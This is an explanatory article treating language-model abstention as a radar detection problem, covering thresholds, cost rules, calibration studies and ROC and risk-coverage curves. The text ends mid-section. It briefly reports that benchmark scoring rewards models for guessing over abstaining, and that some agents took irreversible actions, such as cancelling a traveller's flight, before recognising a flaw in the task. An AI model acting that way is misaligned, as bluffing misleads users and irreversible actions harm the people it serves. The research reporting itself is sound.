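# Radar detection theory and the calibration of abstention in language models

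## Abstention described as a detection problem

Detection theory is the branch of statistics that deals with deciding, from a noisy measurement, whether a signal is present. Radar engineers developed much of it to detect the radio echo of an aircraft or a ship in measurements that always contain noise. A language model abstains when it withholds its answer, for example by writing "I don't know" instead. The decision to abstain resembles the radar decision. The system computes a score for each answer, which separates right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly, and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to show the answer to the user.

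The theory grew out of the Second World War, when radar operators judged by eye which marks on a display were aircraft. In two papers from 1947 and 1948, J. I. Marcum worked out the probability of detecting an echo from its strength relative to the noise. Fehlner, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, later judged these papers definitive. In *The theory of signal detectability* (1954), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox stated the general problem as deciding whether a voltage comes from noise alone or from signal plus noise. Their Michigan colleagues Tanner, Green and Swets applied the mathematics to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint sounds and lights (Acoustics Today, 2021). Machine-learning researchers later adopted the same tools to evaluate classifiers.

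### What a radar receiver measures

A pulsed radar transmits a short burst of radio energy and records what comes back. The distance to an object is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two, so an echo that arrives after one millisecond comes from an object 150 kilometres away. The echo is extremely weak. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (O'Donnell, 2002), a course from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of a transmitter with a peak power of one megawatt and an echo of one microwatt, a trillionth as much.

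The receiver samples the incoming power at regular intervals. Each sample corresponds to one slice of distance, called a range gate. Every gate contains some noise, which is randomly fluctuating power from the receiver's own electronics, the atmosphere and other transmitters. Noise occasionally peaks high enough to look like an aircraft. Clutter, by contrast, consists of real echoes from things nobody is looking for. IEEE's *Clutter* lists terrain, the sea surface, precipitation, birds and insects.

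The radar usually reports a target in any range gate where the power exceeds a threshold. Noise alone sometimes exceeds the threshold, which is a false alarm, and a weak echo sometimes stays below it, which is a miss. O'Donnell (2002), in *Detection of Targets in Noise and Pulse Compression Techniques*, plots about a hundred range gates containing three targets: one well clear of the noise, one marginal and one undetectable. Lowering the threshold would recover the weaker echoes but also let in more noise peaks.

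When the noise is purely random and its average power is known, the false alarm probability follows from a short formula. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* gives it for a single cell as

P(false alarm) = e^(−γ/σ²),

where γ is the threshold and σ² the average noise power. For a false alarm probability of one in a million, the threshold has to sit at about 13.8 times the average noise power. The course text UC Davis' *matched filter* describes that figure, together with a detection probability of 0.9, as typical for a radar. One in a million is less strict than it sounds. A radar that tests a million cells every second would still raise about one false alarm a second, which is why radar engineers work with probabilities so much smaller than anything in the language-model literature.

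Clutter, the unwanted echoes from land, sea and rain, makes a fixed detection threshold unreliable. These echoes are often much stronger than the target's and vary from place to place, so a threshold that works in clear sky fails in rain. Radars therefore use constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which raises or lowers the threshold with a local estimate of the noise.

### How a language model produces an answer and a score

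A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities. Under the standard rule, given by Cacioli (2026) in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. If there were only two tokens, with z values of 2 and 1, the more likely one would have probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

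This procedure does not mark answers as right or wrong. To decide whether to abstain, a system needs a numerical score for each answer, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Researchers obtain these scores in several ways.

The score that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities. Cacioli averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, then flips the sign to get the score. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average logarithm is −0.34, so the score is 0.34. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 0.97. Averaging keeps long answers from getting higher scores merely because they are long.

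Another family of scores measures disagreement among repeated samples. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, draw 20 answers to each question and compare them. One of the scores they use is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability. If ten samples all name Canberra as the capital of Australia, in whatever wording, the entropy is zero. If seven name Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, it is about 0.80. These scores take more computing time because the model has to answer each question many times, but they can work with a closed commercial model that returns only text.

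One can also ask the model how sure it is. A stated confidence of 90% then becomes a score of 10%. Cacioli cites a comparison by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

The last common kind is a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, train theirs on activations from the question alone, using questions the model is already known to answer correctly or incorrectly, and take one minus the estimated chance as the score. A probe needs graded examples and access to the model's activations, but it can catch errors that repeated sampling cannot. Qwen3 4B, one of the four models they tested, gave almost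 the same answer every time to many trivia questions, so semantic entropy was near zero even though some of those answers were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call such wrong answers "confidently wrong", and no threshold on semantic entropy can separate them from right answers that are equally consistent. The probe gave the two groups different scores more often. For Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, however, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did on the same questions. All four models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the pattern could well differ in much larger ones.

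A score and a threshold together make what machine-learning researchers call a selective prediction system, which answers some questions and abstains on the rest. When the score reaches the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system abstains.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the score, each question ends in one of four ways, because the model's answer is either right or wrong and the system either gives it or withholds it. The table below uses 1,000 invented questions, of which the model would get 300 wrong if it answered them all.

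| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System abstains (alarm)** | 210 detections | 70 false alarms | 280 |
| **System answers (no alarm)** | 90 misses | 630 right answers given | 720 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a right answer that the system withholds. A miss is a wrong answer that reaches the user. A detection is a wrong answer that the system withholds. The usual rates are all calculated from these counts, but with different denominators.

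| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence | Share of all questions the model would get wrong | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong answers withheld | 210 / 300 | 70% |
| Miss rate | Share of wrong answers given | 90 / 300 | 30% |
| False alarm rate | Share of right answers withheld | 70 / 700 | 10% |
| Coverage | Share of all questions answered | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
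| Selective risk | Share of given answers that are wrong | 90 / 720 | 12.5% |

The miss rate and the selective risk are easy to confuse because both count the same 90 wrong answers. The miss rate divides them by all the model's wrong answers, including those it withheld, while selective risk divides them by all the answers the user received. Selective risk is the figure a user would notice. Abstention lowers it from 30% to 12.5% but leaves 280 questions unanswered.

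A system that answers every question has no false alarms, and one that always abstains has no misses. Neither system needs a score to do this, so one error rate is of little use for judging a detector without the other.

A withheld answer counts as a false alarm only if it would have been right, so to fill in the table an evaluator has to let the model answer every question, grade the answers and then apply the threshold. A set of questions graded this way is called a calibration set when it is used to choose the threshold. Grading can introduce errors. Cacioli's automatic grader compared each answer with a list of accepted strings. A human check of 1,200 judgments found that it accepted wrong answers at a rate of 1.3% but marked right answers wrong at a rate of 30.1%, mostly because the list lacked an acceptable wording or the model had been wordy. With such a grader, some of the answers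 counted as misses are actually right.

Language models also differ from radar in that their settings change the number of errors there are to find, because the model generates the answer that the detector then tests. A radar receiver's settings have no effect on whether an aircraft is there. For the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Cacioli measured an accuracy of 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0 on the same trivia questions. Error prevalence therefore rose from about 41% to 66%.

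### What counts as the target

Detection theory leaves open which event plays the part of the target, and researchers working on language models have made both choices.

One approach treats an error as the target. Declaring a target then means judging the answer wrong and abstaining, and a false alarm means abstaining when the answer was correct. Li and colleagues take this approach, defining the false alarm rate as the probability of flagging correct output as a hallucination, their word for a fluent answer that is false or nonsensical.

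In the other version, the target is a correct answer. Declaring a target means asserting the answer, and a false alarm means asserting an incorrect one. Cacioli treats correct answers as signal and incorrect ones as noise. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) similarly list "an overly liberal assertion threshold" among the causes of wrong answers.

Either errors or right answers can legitimately be treated as the targets, but the choice changes the detection and false alarm rates reported for the same behaviour. For the 1,000 questions above, treating errors as targets gives a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Treating right answers as targets gives a detection rate of 90% (630 of 700) and a false alarm rate of 30% (90 of 300). A reader who compares false alarm rates across papers without checking the convention could easily conclude that one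 system is three times worse than another, even if the two are identical.

The choice of target matters most when a method comes with a guarantee. Suppose a vendor promises a false alarm rate of at most 10%. If errors are the targets, the system will withhold at most about 70 of the 700 right answers, but the guarantee does not limit the number of wrong answers it gives. A detector that abstained on a random tenth of all questions would meet this guarantee. It would withhold 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 270 of the 900 answers given would be wrong. That is a selective risk of 30%, the same as with no detector. If right answers are the targets, at most about 30 of the 300 wrong answers get through, but the number of needless abstentions is not limited.

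From here on, the target is always an error. An alarm means that the answer is probably wrong, and a false alarm is a needless abstention. A higher score makes an error more likely, just as more power makes a target more likely in radar. Limiting false alarms keeps the system useful, but it does not limit wrong answers. Those have to be limited in another way, for instance by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a needless abstention when choosing the threshold.

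### Abstaining for other reasons

Lack of knowledge is only one reason to withhold an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer and groups the reasons for it into three categories: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The query may be ambiguous or ask for something nobody could know, the model may be unlikely to answer correctly, or the answer may endanger someone's safety or privacy.

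The two-by-two table works well for abstention due to lack of knowledge, but badly for other reasons for abstaining. If a question has no answer, nothing the model could have said would have been right, so the right-hand column is empty and a false alarm cannot occur. Unanswerable questions therefore need a separate test, such as *AbstentionBench* (2025), whose grading instructions accept as an abstention either "I don't know" or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. The answer to an unsafe request may be accurate, in which case a score that detects errors well will be low, but the system should still decline. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that answerability and human values are hard to express in terms of a model's confidence. The main subject here is abstention for lack of knowledge, where an answer exists but the model may not have found it.

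The timing of abstention also matters for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fit to carry out, and the other contains a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should make the agent stop. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random cannot score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents recognised the flaw only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a traveller's flight when the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A question-answering system can avoid this problem because it can withhold an answer after computing it.

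## Choosing the threshold from costs or from an error budget

In the example of 1,000 invented questions, the threshold was already set. There are two standard ways to choose it. An operator can cap one of the error rates, for instance by allowing at most 10% needless abstentions, or can assign a cost to each kind of mistake and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Both methods lead to the same kind of test, but they usually give different thresholds.

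### The likelihood ratio test

Let f₀(x) be the probability density of the score x among right answers, and f₁(x) its density among wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x).

A ratio of 4 means that the score is four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

If we divide the range of scores into narrow bands of width dx, abstaining on every answer in a band adds f₁(x)dx to the detection rate and f₀(x)dx to the false alarm rate. Their ratio, Λ(x), is therefore the detection rate gained per unit of false alarm rate. To maximize the detection rate within a limit on the false alarm rate, we abstain on the band with the highest Λ first, then the next highest, until we reach the limit. This is the likelihood ratio test, in which we abstain when Λ(x) ≥ k for some constant k.

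Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule does better, and the proof is short. Let a*(x) equal 1 where the likelihood ratio test abstains and 0 elsewhere, and let a(x) do the same for a rival rule with no more false alarms. Where Λ(x) ≥ k, neither a* − a nor f₁ − kf₀ is negative. Where Λ(x) < k, neither is positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and integrating it over all scores gives

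D* − D ≥ k(F* − F),

where D and F are the detection and false alarm rates. The rival has no more false alarms, so the right-hand side is at least zero and the rival cannot detect more errors.

If Λ always increases with the score, a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on Λ, so there is no need to compute the ratio. This holds for the standard radar models, where more power always makes a target more likely, but it can fail for language models. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B repeated some wrong answers with near-perfect consistency, so answers with very low semantic entropy could in principle be wrong more often than answers with slightly higher entropy. The optimal test would then abstain at both ends of the entropy scale, which a single threshold cannot do.

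### Fixing the false alarm rate

The Neyman-Pearson method chooses the threshold k so that the false alarm rate equals a set limit, which makes the miss rate as low as that limit permits. When the likelihood ratio Λ rises with the score, the score threshold depends only on the distribution of scores when no target is present. This suits radar, because engineers can measure noise but can rarely say how likely an aircraft is to be in a particular cell or how much harm missing one would do.

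The method also makes the price of a strict allowance visible. For a target whose echo fluctuates in a standard way (the Swerling I model), TU Berlin gives the detection probability as

P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1+S)),

where S is the average ratio of echo power to noise power. The formula follows from the one for noise alone, because adding the echo multiplies the average power by 1 + S and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. With S at 31.6 and one false alarm in a million, the radar detects the target 65% of the time. Allowing one in ten thousand raises this to 75%, so a hundredfold increase in false alarms lowers the miss rate only from 35% to 25%.

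For a language model, the equivalent is to collect the scores of answers known to be right and set the threshold so that only the allowed share of them lies above it. This doesn't require knowing how common errors are or how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Minimising expected cost

The Bayes rule uses both. Let π be the error prevalence, C_F the cost of a needless abstention and C_M the cost of giving a wrong answer. At score x, the expected cost of abstaining is proportional to (1 − π)f₀(x)C_F and that of answering to πf₁(x)C_M. Abstaining is at least as cheap when

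Λ(x) ≥ (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π)/π.

This is the likelihood ratio test again, with k now determined by the costs and the prevalence.

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* applied this reasoning to pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. The version now common in work on language models uses a points system. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

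p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. The system should therefore answer only when its probability of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so three right answers are needed to make up for it.

Chow's rule is the Bayes rule when a needless abstention forgoes 1 point and a miss loses t/(1 − t) points, which gives k = ((1 − t)/t) × ((1 − π)/π). The rule looks simpler in terms of p because p already includes the prevalence. But it works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. An overconfident system that applies t = 0.75 correctly to its own estimates will still answer too often.

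### A worked example

Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of wrong answers follow one with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation, and the model would get 30% of questions wrong. The ratio of the wrong-answer density to the right-answer density is Λ(x) = exp(1.5x − 1.125). With t = 0.75, k = (0.25/0.75) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.78. Solving Λ(x) = k gives a threshold of x ≈ 0.58.

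At this threshold, the system withholds 28% of its right answers and gives 18% of its wrong ones. It answers 56% of all questions, and 9.6% of the answers it gives are wrong. The table compares this threshold with others.

| How the threshold is chosen | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 (a wrong answer loses 1 point) | 1.31 | 9% | 43% | 76% | 16.8% |
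| t = 0.75 (loses 3 points) | 0.58 | 28% | 18% | 56% | 9.6% |
| t = 0.9 (loses 9 points) | −0.15 | 56% | 5% | 32% | 4.6% |
| False alarm budget of 10% | 1.28 | 10% | 41% | 75% | 16.5% |

With t = 0.75, the most doubtful answer the system still gives has a 75% chance of being right. Most of the others are more likely to be right, and the average is about 90%, so about a tenth of the given answers will be wrong rather than a quarter.

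The budget of 10% needless abstentions lets through 41% of the wrong answers. Its threshold of 1.28 is the one Chow's rule would give for t = 0.51, so an operator who picks this budget is acting as if a wrong answer did about as much harm as a needless abstention. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the budget yields an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 0.34 at the threshold of 0.58. Answering every question would lose an average of 0.20 points per question.

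### Stating the threshold in the prompt

So far, a program outside the model has applied the threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating it in the question so that the model can apply it. They propose this because most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is Chow's rule with t = 0. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to select models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

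Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would lose 4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would lose 56.2. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining, since it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the prompt told both models never to abstain.

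In the 2025 proposal, each benchmark question would carry an instruction beginning "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the points for each outcome. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 3. The 2026 paper uses 3.) An equivalent version shifts and rescales the points so that abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing. Exams have long penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. Stating it allows one model to be best at every t. With a hidden penalty, a model that abstains often scores best under one choice of penalty and a model that rarely abstains scores best under another, and developers have no objective way to agree on the right choice.

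Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stating a confidence threshold and scoring by it would change which methods look worthwhile. A model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated threshold, this reduced errors but also cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. With t = 0.5 stated and scored, the same check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. The proposal also only measures how well a model follows a threshold, without making it follow one.

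### Abstaining more without following the threshold

To follow a stated threshold t, a model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare the estimate with t. A model can also abstain more often simply because the prompt mentions abstention, so a rising abstention rate alone doesn't show that it is following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) presents tests designed to distinguish the two behaviors.

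Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Each had three checkpoints, saved at successive stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, for 12 in total. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, both collections of factual questions. In the prompt, Moon told the model that abstaining would earn t and that it should abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a format line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

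The table gives the resulting abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints on average, and for Phi-4, a larger model with 14 billion parameters.

| Stated threshold | 12 checkpoints, no format line | 12 checkpoints, with format line | Phi-4, no format line | Phi-4, with format line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% | 6% | 18% |
| t = 0.5 | 24% | 93% | 17% | 38% |
| t = 0.75 | 20% | 91% | 16% | 40% |
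| t = 0.9 | 19% | 92% | 14% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, adding the format line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the penalty for a wrong answer by nine, so abstention should have risen. Instead, it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the format line and by 5.5 points without it.

With the format line, the 12 checkpoints already abstained on 93% of questions, so they had little room to abstain more. But that does not explain why abstention also failed to rise without the line. Moon also tested four other models whose abstention rates with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and the same change in t raised those rates by at most 3.4 points. Wording had much larger effects. At t = 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold, produced 55%.

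Checking individual questions is a stricter test. If a model's estimate for a question stays fixed, it should never decline at one threshold and then answer at a higher one. Without the format line, the share of questions with at least one such reversal averaged 13.5% across checkpoints and ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%. Moon points out that a stated threshold might change the model's estimate, so a reversal does not prove that the model misapplied the rule, but in either case an operator could not rely on the stated threshold.

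The failure might still come from the model's probability estimates rather than from how it compares them with the threshold t. To check this, Moon supplied the estimate in the prompt. Each prompt showed a question and the model's own answer, and stated the probability that the answer was correct, such as 80%. It then gave the scoring rule and asked the model to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. At 80%, the rule requires answering when t is 0.5 and abstaining when t is 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between those two thresholds, and subtracted the fall in cases where the rule required no change. On this measure, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores t scores 0, and the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

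That figure probably overstates the failure somewhat. Even a model with correctly placed thresholds would score well below 1 if it responded gradually. Moon calculated scores of 0.55, 0.22 and 0.05 for increasingly gradual responses. In Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer also affected the decision about as much as the probability in the prompt. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. So some of these models can compare two numbers, but they hardly do so when the prompt includes their own answer. Two 14-billion-parameter models did better on a smaller version of the full probe, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, but their abstention on their own answers barely changed with t.

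### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon then had a program, instead of the model, compare the model's confidence with t. The program asked the model in a fresh chat whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The model was badly overconfident, so Moon recalibrated this probability with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the raw value to the share of answers that were right. The program gave the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded t. In the terms used here, the score is one minus the recalibrated probability and the threshold is 1 − t.

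With an external threshold, raising t can only reduce the number of answers. Average coverage on the 500 questions was 46% at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while coverage with the format line in the prompt was 7% to 9% at every threshold. On the points scale where abstaining earns 0, the external threshold scored 0.134 points more per question than the format line at t = 0.5, and it scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the advantage was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.9 it was 0.063, but changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would have erased it. Most of the gain at t = 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, neither was clearly better at picking which questions to answer.

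These results used recalibration curves fitted to grades from the same set of 500 questions, excluding each question's own grade. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the external threshold at t = 0.75 answered 29% of questions and scored about 0.28 points per question below the format line. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The curve overstated the chance of being right on PopQA, so answers that should have fallen below the threshold passed it. The reverse transfer, from PopQA to TriviaQA, erred towards caution, clearly beating the format line at t = 0.5 and roughly matching it at t = 0.75.

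An external threshold therefore needs graded questions similar to those it will be applied to, though perhaps not very many. For the final OLMo 3 checkpoint at t = 0.75, a curve fitted to 100 graded TriviaQA questions lost points on average. With 200 it gained 0.023 points per question, and with all 2,540 it gained 0.036.

### Larger models and models trained for a penalty

Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and there is evidence that larger models use confidence, and partly stated thresholds, to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty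 did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that models have and use something like an internal threshold, but the threshold may not be in a useful place. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, down from 63.7%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The 77% figure may also depend on the prompt's warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

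Kumaran and colleagues then stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. According to Moon's summary, these models abstained more as the threshold rose but still deviated from it. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule would never abstain. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. This fits Moon's finding that wording matters greatly.

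The four models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) also abstained more as t rose from 0 to 0.9, but they still answered too often. At t = 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At 0.9 they lost between 1.01 and 1.50 points per question, according to the figures Moon quotes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports an even weaker response. Frontier models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, despite warnings of severe penalties. SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts give a model more reason to abstain, which may account for part of the difference.

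Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot undo training that rewards any answer over none, so they change the training. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and receives +1 for each right answer, 0 for each abstention and −λ for each wrong answer. When λ = t/(1 − t), these rewards are the points in Chow's rule. Moon reports that models each trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

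Moon had similar trouble when training OLMo 3 on examples with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, an unseen threshold where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 90% when Moon asked it to keep the reply short. After training on four thresholds, the model correctly answered fewer questions as t rose, with 64%, 27% and 5% answered at t = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, but asking for a short reply still disrupted this pattern. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen t = 0.75 from -0.054 to 0.088 points per question, though Moon ran this only once, on 500 questions.

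Training a model for a single penalty looks like the strongest option at high stakes when an operator's costs stay the same. If costs differ between users or change over time, this approach would require a separate model for each penalty, whereas an external threshold can be moved without retraining.

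## ROC curves, risk-coverage curves and the effect of error prevalence

The rules for choosing a threshold assume that the score has already been chosen. Evaluators can compare two scores across all thresholds before deciding how to weigh different errors or what error rate to allow. Radar engineers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate, while researchers in selective prediction plot selective risk against coverage. Both plots use the same scores and grades, but converting one into the other requires the error prevalence.

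### Tracing an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, four of them wrongly. Listed from the highest score to the lowest, with W for wrong and R for right, the answers are:

W W R W R R W R R R

When the threshold is above every score, the system withholds nothing, so both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold past the first answer's score withholds one of the four wrong answers, which moves the curve up by a quarter. The second answer is also wrong, so the curve rises to a half. The third is right, so the curve moves one sixth to the right. After ten steps the curve reaches the top right corner, where the system withholds everything.

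A perfect score produces a curve that goes straight up and then straight across, and a score unrelated to correctness produces one near the diagonal. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so taking the logarithm of every score leaves it unchanged. With many answers, the staircase becomes a smooth curve whose slope at each threshold is the likelihood ratio Λ there. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is therefore where the slope equals k, the constant in the Bayes rule.

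On the ROC curve for the earlier example with two normal distributions, the detection rate is 20% at a false alarm rate of 1%, 59% at 10%, 84% at 30% and 93% at 50%.

### The area under the ROC curve

The usual single-number summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, or AUROC. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defines it as the probability that an error receives a higher uncertainty score than a non-error. The ten answers above form 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong one has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. For the two normal distributions it is 0.86. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review for medical researchers, notes that the area is also the average detection rate over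 all false alarm rates from 0 to 1.

AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the error prevalence, which makes it convenient for benchmarks. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 methods of detecting hallucinations, uses it as the main measure. But for the same reason, users cannot work out from AUROC how many of the answers they receive will be wrong. AUROC also gives false alarm rates between 80% and 90% as much weight as those between 0% and 10%, although hardly anyone would run a system that withholds 80% of its correct answers.

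The averaging is most misleading when two ROC curves cross, because one score is then better at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* gives the example of two measurements for locating the source of an abnormal heart rhythm. Both had an area of 0.74, but one could still be better where false alarms must be rare. An evaluator can instead compute the area over only the acceptable false alarm rates. According to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, this partial area can depend strongly on the chosen range, and the comparison may lack statistical power.

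### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage. The evaluator traces it by going through the same list from the other end, starting with the lowest score. In the example, the first three answers are right, so selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 30%. The fourth is wrong, which raises the risk to 25%. Two more right answers bring it down to 17% at a coverage of 60%. At full coverage it is 40%, the error prevalence. The curve can fall as coverage rises because each right answer added after an error lowers the share of answers that are wrong.

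Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted the risk-coverage curve for a program that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The program mislabelled about 29% of 10,000 test images when it had to label them all. When it could skip the half it was least sure about, it mislabelled about 6% of the rest.

An operator can read a working threshold from such a curve. *SpanUQ* (2026) scores short spans of text written by a language model and uses human judgments of whether each span is correct. Withholding the 20% of spans with the highest scores reduced the share of wrong ones from 18.6% to 10.5%. Perfect scoring could have removed every error by withholding the same 20%, so these scores achieved 44% of the possible reduction.

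### Converting between the two curves

Let q be the error prevalence (π in the Bayes rule), F the false alarm rate and M the miss rate. Right answers make up a share 1 − q of all questions, and the system gives a fraction 1 − F of them. Wrong answers make up the share q, and the system gives a fraction M of those. Therefore

coverage = (1 − q)(1 − F) + qM

selective risk = qM / coverage.

For the 1,000 invented questions, the formulas give the same 72% and 12.5% as counting the answers did.

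Inverting the formulas gives a miss rate of risk × coverage / q and a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − risk) × coverage / (1 − q). For the *SpanUQ* result, these rates are 45% and 12%. About half of the withheld spans were correct, which cannot be worked out from the fall in error rate from 18.6% to 10.5% alone.

Dividing the share of wrong answers given, qM, by the share of right answers given, (1 − q)(1 − F), puts the role of prevalence in a single factor:

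risk / (1 − risk) = [q / (1 − q)] × [M / (1 − F)].

A point on the ROC curve determines the second factor but not the first, so one ROC curve yields a different risk-coverage curve for each prevalence. The table covers four points on the ROC curve of the two normal distributions at three prevalences. Each cell shows coverage, then selective risk.

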